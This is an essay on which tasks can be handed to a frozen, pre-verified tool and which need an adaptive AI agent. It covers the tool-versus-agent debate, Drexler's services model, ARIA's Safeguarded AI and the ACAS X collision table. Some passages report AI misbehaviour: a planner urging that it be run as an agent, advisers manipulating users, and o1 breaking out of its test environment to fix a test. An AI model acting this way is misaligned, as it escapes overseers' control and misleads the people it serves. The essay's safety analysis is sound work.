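# Which real tasks resist separation into a frozen tool and an agentic designer

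## What it means to separate a tool from its designer

One proposal for making capable AI safer splits a job into two stages. First, an AI agent, usually working with people, designs a tool, such as a program, a table of responses or a trained model. After people and automatic checkers have examined the tool, it runs without the agent and stays unchanged until a new version replaces it. An agent here is a system that chooses its next action by its own reasoning about a goal and what it has just observed. A frozen tool's rule of behaviour is complete before anyone switches it on. The designer is whoever builds, tests and revises the tool, and may be a team of engineers, an AI agent or a mixture.

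Engineers separate a tool from its designer so that they can inspect the tool before deploying it. They can spend months attacking a frozen tool and proving theorems about it, then deploy exactly what they examined. If they instead deploy an agent that keeps making choices, they have examined only a sample of its past choices, and it may later take actions nobody checked. A tool can also go wrong in an untested situation, but a narrow tool can do only a few things, and its rule is often short enough for someone to read.

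Versions of the proposal differ a good deal in how much checking they require. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) separates AI development from AI application as a general pattern for the field, while *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for mathematical proof. In the latter, an AI discovers an algorithm and then rewrites it as proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet a stated requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro thought neural networks might well discover the algorithm, but they expected that the deployed code would generally not be a neural network because the internals would be too messy to verify. David Dalrymple described a similar aim for a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which was to use general-purpose AI "to construct guaranteeable domain-specific AI systems"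 for high-risk settings. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on software that lets fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artefacts.

A task is separable if a frozen tool can do it acceptably between releases, with the designer absent. A tool that does somewhat worse than an attentive expert may still be acceptable.

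### Fixed plans, fixed policies and fixed learners

People use the word "fixed" for systems that behave very differently. A fixed plan is a list of actions to carry out regardless of what happens along the way. A garden sprinkler follows one if it comes on at six whether or not it is raining. A fixed policy is an unchanging rule that gives an action for each observation. A thermostat follows one if it always turns the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It responds to the room's temperature all day, but its rule stays the same.

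Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, used the example of a robot in an office building to explain why a plan is often not enough. The robot sometimes overshoots or mistakes a corridor for a corner, so a list of moves would soon go wrong. They replaced the list with a mapping from situations to actions. The robot also needs memory, because different places can look alike. Their method keeps a probability for every place the robot might be and updates those probabilities after each move using a fixed formula. In a small example, four squares stand in a row and the third is the goal. The robot knows only that it is on one of the three ordinary squares, so each starts with a probability of one third. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. The probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.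 After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is on the easternmost square is 0.74.

A fixed learner picks up information during use and acts on it, even though its code or its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) do not change. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a theory of how training across many tasks can produce such a network. The network's memory keeps a running summary of the evidence, much as the robot's probabilities do, and the network uses that summary to adapt to each new task. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the result as a model with fixed weights that carries out an adaptive algorithm in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs.

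A language model with frozen weights is the most familiar fixed learner, but its behavior can still change considerably. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small open model 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database. Replaying the model's earlier attempts in its context, the text it reads before acting, raised mean success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates to the best of these replay methods raised it only to 51.6%. Replay also made the model frequently skip inspecting and verifying the task in front of it. A safety test run on the same weights with an empty context would have missed that habit.

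The change can also outlast a single conversation. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) attached an external memory to a frozen model that handled simulated bank customers. After each conversation the agent wrote itself a rule, and no person edited the rules. The open-weights model Mistral Large reached 1.6 times its baseline success rate when it received only right-or-wrong verdicts, and 2.6 times when it received corrections after its failures. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), which also proposes leaving the model unchanged and letting its memory grow, most language-model agents already run on frozen weights because retraining is costly.

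A general language model with frozen weights meets the definition of a frozen tool, but it is hardly one for the purpose of inspection, because it can make a plan partway through a conversation or act on something it has just read. Strictly speaking, the thermostat, the robot and the language model all follow a fixed rule from what they have observed to what they do. The practical difference is that the robot's designer can list beforehand everything the robot could come to believe, namely that it is on one square or another, and nobody can do this for a model that reads free text. Freezing the memory as well helps somewhat. When Tablan and colleagues let each of two models read the other's memory with writing switched off, both still beat their own no-memory baselines, by 22 and 7 percentage points. A designer could test and release such a package, but it would still adapt within each conversation,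 so a tester would have to limit what text can reach it and what its outputs can affect.

### Why needing feedback does not make a task resist

A task that needs constant feedback does not necessarily need an agent. The thermostat is one example, and a general argument also supports this conclusion.

Suppose that a task ends after a known number of steps, T. Each step offers a choice of m actions and produces one of k possible observations, and the designer knows the relevant probabilities and the score to maximise. Kaelbling and colleagues draw a policy for such a task as a tree. The top node holds the first action, each possible observation leads down a branch to a node with the next action, and so on to the last step. The tree has

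1 + k + k² + … + k^(T−1)

nodes. Calling that number N, there are m^N different trees. This is an absurdly large number, but it is finite, and each tree has a definite expected score, so at least one tree has the highest. Written out, the winning tree is a lookup table: find the row for everything observed so far and take the action in it. An agent that reasons afresh at every step cannot beat the table on average, because whatever the agent would do after each history is itself one of the trees. If it sometimes acts at random it is a mixture of trees, and a mixture cannot score above the best of its ingredients.

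In principle, then, any fully specified task of this finite kind has an optimal fixed policy, however much feedback it involves. But the policy may have to cover too many possible histories to check. Ten yes/no observations give 1,024 histories, which a person could review in a week. Fifty give about 10^15, which would take a program about 36 years to check at a million per second.

Ginsberg (1989) made this point in *Universal Planning* against researchers who hoped to give robots a response to every situation. A robot with n yes/no sensors faces up to 2^n situations, and he showed by counting circuits that the hardware needed for a typical table of responses grows at about the same exponential rate. He also noted that a chess player who sets a trap need not plan for every bad reply, whereas a complete table must cover them all. In another of his examples, a baby keeps disturbing someone's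 tower of blocks, and the person may end up locking the baby in the bathroom. That response depends on facts, such as whose baby it is, that few designers would have thought to include.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied in the same issue of the magazine that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions and would equally prove that vision and business data processing are impossible. Real tasks have structure, which a system that keeps a little state can exploit. Ginsberg had offered stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a hard case, so Chapman built Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of labelled blocks. It combined a visual system that tracks a handful of marked points with a fixed circuit of 152 gates, and it acted correctly in all 45! (about 10^56) arrangements of 45 blocks. It could do this because it ignored nearly everything about an arrangement,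 including which blocks lay on top of the one it needed, since it moved them all to the table anyway.

Chapman seems right that the size of the full table is no evidence that a task resists separation, because a short rule may generate the same behaviour. But somebody has to find the short rule, and Chapman found his in a toy world with simulated vision. He conceded that Pengi, the larger system behind Blockhead, could not detect some kinds of novelty. Ginsberg's conclusion was milder than his title. He thought it impractical to prepare a response to every situation but quite practical to prepare for the likely ones, provided that something can replan when an unlikely one arises. In his rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he found common ground in a distinction between rules that cover all situations and stored plans that cover only some.

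Complexity theory gives reason to expect that some tasks have no short rule worth having. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that when the decision-maker sees only part of the state of the world, most likely no efficient program can carry out an optimal policy in general, even after unlimited preparation. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000), finding the best small policy is also computationally hard, and so is calculating exactly how well a given small policy will do. These results concern worst cases and optimal behaviour, whereas a separable task needs only acceptable behaviour, and simulation can estimate a policy's score to within a margin. Still, they mean that even extensive work in the design phase will not always yield a compact tool.

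A task can therefore resist separation for three reasons, none of which is a need for feedback. The designer may be unable to find the policy in advance, perhaps because the necessary facts do not exist yet. The policy may exist but be impossible to state compactly enough for anyone to check. Or the designer may find a policy that can be checked, but it goes out of date before the next release.

### Five questions to put to a task

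A task's details determine which of these obstacles it faces, and five questions identify those details. The same questions apply to an aircraft's collision alarm, a shop, and a research project.

1. Can the designer specify the goal beforehand?
2. Do conditions hold long enough between releases?
3. Is checking the tool cheaper than doing the task?
4. Are exceptions rare, recognisable and survivable?
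5. Do other parties adapt against the tool?

A specification is a statement, made before use, of what counts as acceptable behaviour. Some specifications are easy to write, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. They contrast it with "don't drive humanity extinct", which nobody knows how to formalise. Better proof tools do not solve this problem, because a tool can provably meet the wrong specification. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people will have to audit both carefully.

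Every specification also relies on assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a scheme in which a verifier shows that a system satisfies a safety specification with respect to a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system will act. The guarantee is only as good as that description. Drift is a change in the world that makes a tool's rule wrong or out of date. After drift, the proof is still valid for the world model, but the model no longer matches the world. Whether a frozen tool remains adequate depends on how fast the world drifts compared with how often new versions are released. A rule that stays correct for a year is good enough for a tool updated monthly, but not for one that takes three years to recertify.

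Verification means showing, by proof or by testing, that a tool meets its specification under stated conditions. The case for separation relies heavily on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so people can let an untrusted AI find it. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood expert attackers on real machines, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. She also notes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. Where no proof is available, it may be enough to have a grader, an automatic check that scores a candidate result without human judgment. A laborious check can be worth the effort for a tool that runs a million times, but seldom is for one that runs once.

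An exception is any case outside the tool's operating conditions, the range of situations for which people designed and checked it. The tool must reject an exception, withstand it or hand it over. Recent systems hand it over. *Auto* (2026) describes a compiler that turns an agent's repeated behaviour into a fixed program and places a statistically calibrated guard in front of it. Unfamiliar inputs go back to the original agent, and a record of what the agent did is used to build the next version. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds and validates tools before deployment, and the agent in production calls them, writing new code only when it needs to. Both designs work only if the system detects that a case is unfamiliar and has time to hand it over. Both also need an agent to remain available. If the agent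 handles only one case in a thousand, the tool is doing the job, but at one in three the task has not really separated.

The last question is whether any people, firms or programs gain when the tool fails. Unlike changing weather, an opponent can probe a frozen tool for a situation it handles badly, then create that situation repeatedly until the next release. Some frozen tools can withstand this. For example, a proof that nobody gets in without credentials holds against every intruder if the specification covers all the ways in. The danger is greatest where good performance depends on predicting how others will behave, because they can change their behaviour in response to the tool.

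### When freezing pays: an illustration

The questions about drift, checking and exceptions come together in a simple calculation. The figures in it are invented, to illustrate the reasoning.

Let a tool cost t a day to run. Breaking changes, those that make its rule wrong, arrive at an average rate of h per day. Each one costs R for redesign, including fresh checks, and leaves the tool wrong for d days until repair, at a loss of L per day. The average daily cost of the tool is then

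t + h(R + dL).

If an agent that does the work directly has a daily cost of a, freezing is cheaper as long as h is below (a − t)/(R + dL). With t = 1, R = 200, d = 1, L = 100 and a = 50, the threshold is 49/300, or about 0.16 changes a day, so freezing is cheaper when changes come less often than about once every six days.

The formula holds only when h times d is small enough that one repair normally finishes before the next change arrives. At the threshold, h times d is 0.16, which is tolerable. If repairs took five days and changes came every six, the tool would be broken most of the time and the formula would be of little use.

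The result is sensitive to the daily loss, L. If L rises from 100 to 1,000, as it might for a tool that sends out wrong payments, freezing is worthwhile only if changes are at least 24 days apart. A lower redesign cost, R, shortens the break-even interval, and AI designers may well lower R. They do less to reduce the checking part of R, since Tablan and colleagues count a fresh evaluation and safety cycle among the costs of every update to a model's weights. If exceptions make up a tenth of the work and go to an agent at the same rates, t rises by 5 and the break-even interval by most of a day.

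The comparison favors the agent in assuming that it absorbs every change at once and makes no costly mistakes. It also leaves out the risk that the agent does something nobody checked, which was the reason for freezing the tool in the first place. Someone who valued avoiding that risk at another 50 a day would accept a breaking change about every three days. Cohen (2026) found that hand-built fixed workflows were generally both cheaper and more accurate than workflows that an agent planned as it went. Researchers have also measured how soon a compiled program recovers its cost in routine web and office work.

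The number d is probably the easiest to get wrong, because it is measured from the change, not from when somebody notices it. A tool that stops with an error message may be back in service the next day. But if a tool keeps producing plausible wrong answers for a month, at a loss of 100 a day, the loss reaches 3,000 before anyone starts repairing it, which is the cost of fifteen redesigns.

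## The dispute over keeping AI agents in development and out of use

People have argued since at least 2012 about whether capable AI can do its work as a tool. The debate first centered on the distinction between working out an answer and acting on it, but by 2019 it had moved to the distinction between developing a system and using it. Several well-known objections are strong against the first distinction but much weaker against the second.

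### Displaying an answer or acting on it

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working towards safe superintelligent AI, for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. His argument, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky wrote a short set of instructions for a tool and another for an agent, both of which begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then shows a person the calculation, with the action's likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. Wherever programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, he argued, they can leave out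 the second step. *Tools versus agents*, an early response, applied both sets of instructions to the request to "prevent human suffering". One plan is to cure all diseases and another is to kill everybody, and a person who sees both on a screen can refuse the second.

Karnofsky expected the objection that a tool must gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more, and that people could stop reviewing these requests, one domain at a time, once the process had worked as intended. Others had told him that powerful AI would come from programs that rewrite themselves. He suggested a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a new tool, which is close to a release cycle. He thought that people who would build agents anyway in a race for power would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy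 was security.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the same year that the calculating step is much less harmless than it sounds. Even Google Maps does not check every route, so its answer depends on both how it searches and what it searches for. Harder problems need inventive searching. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by doing research and writing new software, and an AI that outdid them would need the same abilities. He thought a planner that capable could be dangerous even if it only gave advice.

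He also doubted that people could check the advice. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, its users cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Scoring the planner on how well people understand its predictions does not help much, since an accurate but depressing prediction can drive a patient to despair. If the score depends only on the outcome, a false explanation scores well whenever it leads the user to the right action.

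Drexler later proposed a partial solution to the problem of manipulation, scoring advice on the result expected if someone follows it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client adopts it and nothing otherwise. If the score is based on actual results, persuasion that raises the chance of adoption from 50% to 90% raises the adviser's expected score from 5 to 9. Under Drexler's rule, the score is 10 either way, so training does not reward persuasion. He conceded that advisers competing for customers would still face pressure to produce appealing messages.

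Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example also supports separation. Decades of research went into the solver, but the finished program can solve a new cube without doing any research. The protein task can also be separated this way. In a later online discussion of AI risk, one participant proposed asking an AI for design tools instead of designs. The AI would write software that predicts how arrangements of atoms behave, and people would test its predictions piece by piece, then use it to do the designing themselves. The AI would find it harder to slip in a harmful design because people would be choosing the atoms. The proposal assumes an AI that is strong enough to write the software but too weak to manipulate its users through the code, and its supporters admitted that nobody had shown this to be possible. Testing also covers only the kinds of molecule that people can measure. Still, testing one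 predictor many times is far more manageable than trusting a thousand separate answers.

*Tools want to become agents* raises a different worry, that a planner asked for the best use of its owner's resources might count itself among them and recommend that the owner run it as an agent. This can happen only if the planner's possible outputs include such a plan. It can't happen with a route finder, for example, because a route finder outputs only routes.

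Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without a person's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver, and a trading program places orders in microseconds. This is a good reply to Karnofsky's claim that software normally works by making suggestions. But a fuel controller is also a clear case of a frozen tool, because it acts thousands of times an hour by a rule that engineers settled beforehand. The division between development and use depends on whether the rule is fixed, not on whether a person approves each action.

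### Drexler's services

Drexler built his 2019 model on that division. He calls the basic unit a service, which Rohin Shah's summary defines as an AI system that does a limited job with limited time and resources. Translating a document is an example. Developing a new service is also a job that a service can do, so a large enough collection of services could in time cover anything people want done. Drexler calls such a collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his phrase, "stable systems build stable systems", meaning that neither the translator nor the system that develops translators rewrites itself.

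This arrangement has several practical advantages. A translation system doesn't need to include the systems used to develop it, and developers can spend far more computation on building it than anyone spends on running it. They can also pool experience from many deployed copies when they prepare the next version. Perhaps the most important advantage, in Drexler's view, is that developers can test a stable product extensively before they release it.

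Drexler's model assumes that a system can be extremely good at a task without learning while it performs it. Shah objected that a trained system with access to an external memory might plan or learn in use even though its training has ended. Tablan and colleagues' simulated bank agents have since done roughly this, writing themselves new rules between conversations while their weights stayed frozen. Drexler's premise holds for a system that keeps nothing from one job to the next, but people have to build the system that way.

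Drexler took engineering design as his test case because it looks like a job for a dangerous agent: a good design system must discuss what people want, model the physical world and produce plans. He split the work into layers. One layer talks with the client and turns sketches and wishes into an informal concept. Another turns the concept into a technical specification, consulting the client as needed. The core is a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Successful designs go into a shared library, and experience with the finished products informs later work. No part is assigned to improve itself or to steer the world at large. Drexler expected competition for efficiency to eliminate activity unrelated to the task. He also thought that human involvement would add little work, because finding out what the client wants is part of designing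 anything.

Drexler's account of competition depends on how quickly a decision must be made. He granted that in "tactical" work, such as steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or trading in fast markets, the need for speed would push people to let AI act directly. At the strategic level, the stakes are higher and people have time to make the decisions themselves, and an AI that can make excellent choices can also offer them excellent options. People can also choose a policy slowly and have something else execute it quickly. American planners, for example, have revised nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for immediate retaliation. Drexler's argument therefore requires that surprises demanding a new strategy within seconds be rare. He judged that they would be but had no data, and their frequency surely differs between a missile battery and a shipping company.

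The AI services Drexler described include "stable, task-oriented AI agents", and he expected that a world with comprehensive services could also build general, open-ended ones. He questioned whether anyone would gain much from giving such an agent a broad goal like curing cancer. Biomedical research consists of many different jobs, such as running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money and treating patients, and law and ethics already require human oversight of several of them. Drexler's limits concern how broad a system's goal is and how free it is to change itself, so they can allow an agent with a bounded job and don't require a completely frozen tool.

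### Why agents might win anyway

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern, gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The first is that people are slow. If a person's approval takes up a fraction h of the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h, so approval that takes half the time limits the gain to a doubling. As the machine improves, waiting for approval accounts for nearly all of the remaining time, and the case for removing the person grows. The second reason is that customers want results more than advice; for example, they would rather be taken to their destination than given directions.

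In Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the people on the other side made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Since then, people have come to contribute mainly by preparing the program's openings before the game. This fits the division between development and use, which would have people help prepare the program but not take part in its use. The argument from speed is strong against Karnofsky's tool, which waits for a person every time, but a frozen tool that acts on its own loses no time to approval.

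Gwern's second argument is that agents will be better even at pure thinking. A system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how long to compute. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within a degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees above which a part fails. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of a thousand tests. If each test instead halves the remaining range, ten are enough, since 2^10 is 1,024. Other gains on his list are smaller. A well-chosen experimental design may beat a naive one by 50% or more, which is useful but hardly decisive. He also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and superhuman strength only after playing against itself.

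Most of these choices, however, happen before anyone uses the product. AlphaGo did its exploring in training. The engineer runs ten tests, and a cut-off switch set to a single number then protects the machine for years. Other choices happen during use but follow a fixed rule. A program of a few lines can split the range in half, and the attention mechanisms Gwern discusses, which let a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input, run on weights already set in training. His argument counts against a frozen tool only where the system must investigate each new case and nobody can write down in advance how to do so. Such cases exist, and may be common in open-ended research, but they cover much less than the claim in the essay's summary that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems".

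Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. Agents therefore include tools as a special case, and the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. If V is the value of the best system of each kind, then

V(agent) ≥ V(tool).

The inequality is correct, and Gwern states some of its conditions himself. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time ahead of it to repay the cost of exploring. He notes too that a reader could accept the proof and still think the two kinds equally intelligent. It does not show that the gap is large on any particular task, and it leaves out the cost of making sure that the system is safe. If C is that cost, a buyer should prefer the agent only when

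V(agent) − V(tool) > C(agent) − C(tool).

The proof shows that the left side, the agent's extra earnings, is not negative. The right side, the extra cost of supervising it, is usually positive, because a system that can do more things takes more checking. With invented figures, an agent that earns 105 a day and costs 10 to supervise nets 95, while a tool that earns 100 and costs 2 nets 98. Gwern's tool is also limited to talking. If a frozen tool may act, the lookup-table argument gives the reverse inequality for any fully specified task of finite length, so the best agent and the best table perform equally well. Any real advantage for agents has to come from the difficulty of finding the table, checking it and keeping it up to date.

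*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that engineers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it act more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The argument is a serious objection to releasing a large general model and calling it a tool. It has little force against a cut-off switch, though it does affect how far to trust the AI that designed the switch.

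### Strong services and weak ones

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) argues that Drexler's services would be hard to make safe individually if they were powerful, and hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent if they were weak. Ngo accepts that specialised services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before any one system can do everything, but he doubts that they will remain the best way to do those jobs.

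Part of his evidence was his experience of writing the piece. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how to give the understanding to one service and the writing to another. He did not mind an AI having internal parts, but he objected to requiring people to specify those parts, or even to understand them, when systems trained as a whole were already beating systems that people had divided up by hand.

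A person or system also has to combine the services. Ngo imagined an overseer that assigns work to them, follows long-term plans and understands the world broadly. An overseer with its own goal could use all the services to pursue it. He also expected firms to remove people from the process, because a chief executive who cannot improve on the AI's strategy is an unnecessary expense. Shah replied that a person could check an AI adviser's proposals without slowing a company down much. Ngo thought the AI would then be the real chief executive, with the person acting somewhat like a board of directors.

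Shah defended Drexler only in part. In his summary of Drexler, he wrote that services would probably come first but that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. He and Ngo came close to agreeing on what divides the two views. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case the question was how well such a divided system could compete, and Shah said he would make that argument. Elsewhere Shah compared CAIS to iterated amplification, a scheme for answering hard questions by breaking them into easier ones, and called the ability to decompose problems the key piece.

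Wei Dai, commenting on the same summary, feared that dangerous services might come before protective ones, because inventing a technology may take only narrow skill, while predicting how it will disrupt society takes broad judgment. He also asked what would stop somebody from taking a strategic planner, removing the part that explains plans to people, and passing its plans straight to a machine. Nothing in the design prevents this, because the division between development and use is a practice that people can abandon.

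Developments since 2019 have favoured Ngo and Shah on whether developers would build general systems. Drexler found it difficult to imagine developers training one generic system for all of biomedical research, but companies now sell general models that write software, translate and analyse experiments. However, a general model can design narrow tools that then work without it, so its breadth does not show whether a given job needs its continued involvement.

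### ARIA's change of plan

The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British research agency, was the most ambitious attempt to settle part of this dispute through practical demonstrations. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to use frontier AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as balancing an energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. The demonstrations were meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act on the world only through verified gatekeepers.

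In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency had stopped the second phase of its machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explained that he had expected to fund none of the applicants because frontier models were improving so fast that the abilities those teams would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for the work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

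The programme that Ammann now directs later cancelled a second call too, for applications in physical sectors. It said this was because rapid progress had disproved a hypothesis behind the plan, that high-risk AI with both civilian and military or criminal uses might not become openly available. Demonstrating a safer way to deploy AI is less useful once people can already buy the riskier one. Cybersecurity looked more urgent, and eight projects in that field received £22 million. Dalrymple had also said that results come faster in information technology.

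None of these reasons shows that grids or supply chains resist verification. The first-phase projects in those sectors continued. In one, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 still lists energy, transport and medical devices as targets. For some of them, it describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, all certified as one system. This is a frozen tool with a built-in way to handle exceptions.

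Under the thesis, AI agents would back their verified artefacts with certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that establish a property such as stability. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling until a system comes to rest. If a controller halves the error at every step, the square of the error falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. One line of algebra proves this for every possible starting error, without simulation. No person could write such a function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid. Ammann hopes that AI can find one through training, and that the program that checks it can stay small enough to trust.

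So the change of plan is little evidence about which physical tasks are separable, but it means the programme will not run some of the trials that might have shown this. The older arguments cannot replace those trials, because each side reasoned from examples that suited it. Karnofsky used route finding, where the goal is plain and the answer is easy to display. Drexler used translation and engineering design, which already come in stages. Ngo used writing an essay about ideas he was still making up his mind about. Each may well be right about his own example. People find out how much of an ordinary job a frozen tool can take over, and how often the work comes back to someone who has to think, by trying to divide that job.

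## Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation engineers divided a job in this way decades ago. Pilots and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart for almost all of a flight. In the last minute before a possible collision, an automatic system on board detects the other aircraft and tells the pilots which way to move. Airliners now use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its intended successor, ACAS X, separates the tool from its designer about as cleanly as any real system. An optimiser computes a table of numbers on the ground, and the aircraft carries the finished table.

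Both systems give two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft so that they can look for it. A resolution advisory is a command, such as "climb", that takes priority over a controller's instructions under pilots' procedures.

### From rules to a table

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS as running on a large collection of if-then rules. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If they will pass too close too soon, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, then the mildest command that achieves a minimum separation. Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots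 obey.

The rules have proved hard to revise because changing one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that engineers struggle to predict. Even small changes therefore need extensive analysis. Traffic has also grown denser than TCAS's designers assumed, and the system now issues many unnecessary alerts around busy airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting a replacement in the early 2010s.

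### Building the table

The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. Such a process describes repeated choices using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward or cost. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

In the version for airliners, which commands only vertical movements, a state consists of five variables: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Using that time in place of all the horizontal variables keeps the table to a manageable size. The actions are the possible advisories. The probabilities account for random accelerations by the other aircraft and varying delays before the pilot responds. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing,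 strengthening or reversing a command carries a smaller one. Without the smaller penalties, the best policy would issue commands at the slightest risk, and pilots would stop trusting them.

An optimiser then fills in the table by dynamic programming, which means solving the problem backwards from the end. If Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, then

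Q(s, a) = cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest Q available in s′. Just before closest approach, V is simply the cost of the outcome. Each earlier column of the table uses the column after it.

A small invented version has three steps before closest approach and two actions, staying quiet or telling the pilot to move away. The state is the vertical gap, counted in levels. A gap of 0 at closest approach is a collision, which carries a penalty of 100. Staying quiet has no penalty, and the gap then shrinks by one level with probability 1/4, stays the same with probability 1/2 and grows by one level with probability 1/4. If the gap is already 0, it stays or grows by one level with equal probability. A command to move away carries a penalty of 10. It widens the gap by one level with probability 3/4; otherwise the pilot responds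 too slowly and the gap stays the same.

With one step left and a gap of 1, staying quiet costs 100/4 = 25 on average, while a command costs 10 and rules out a collision. From a gap of 0, staying quiet costs 50 and a command costs 10 + 100/4 = 35. From a gap of 2 there is no danger. With two steps left, these lowest costs (35, 10 and 0) take the place of final outcomes. From a gap of 1, staying quiet costs 35/4 + 10/2 + 0 = 13.75 and a command costs 10 + 10/4 + 0 = 12.5, so the command is slightly better. The whole table is:

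| Gap | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **quiet 17.5**, command 25 | **quiet 22.5**, command 26.25 | quiet 50, **command 35** |
| 1 | **quiet 12.5**, command 15 | quiet 13.75, **command 12.5** | quiet 25, **command 10** |
| 2 | **quiet 4.4**, command 10.6 | **quiet 2.5**, command 10 | **quiet 0**, command 10 |

Surprisingly, the best action at a gap of 0 with two steps left is to wait, even though the aircraft are on a collision course. A gap opens by chance half the time, and there is still one more opportunity to issue a command. Katz and colleagues show the same pattern in a simplified version of the real policy. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, the policy issues no command until it is clearer whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. It also issues no command at the end, when neither climbing nor descending would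 help.

In flight, the computer reads the costs for the current state from the table, interpolating between grid points, and picks the lowest-cost action. Because its sensors are imprecise, it weights the entries by the probability of each state. In the example, if two steps remain and the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected cost is (22.5 + 13.75)/2, or about 18.1, for staying quiet and about 19.4 for issuing a command, so the system waits. This weighting is an approximation, because an exact solution is intractable in general, but it needs very little computation and the rule stays fixed.

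Engineers add some requirements by hand, as extra penalties applied during the lookup. One discourages commands to descend when the aircraft is near the ground. Another coordinates two equipped aircraft. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft's system then heavily penalises climbing. A manufacturer updates the optimised part by loading a new table.

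### Checking the table

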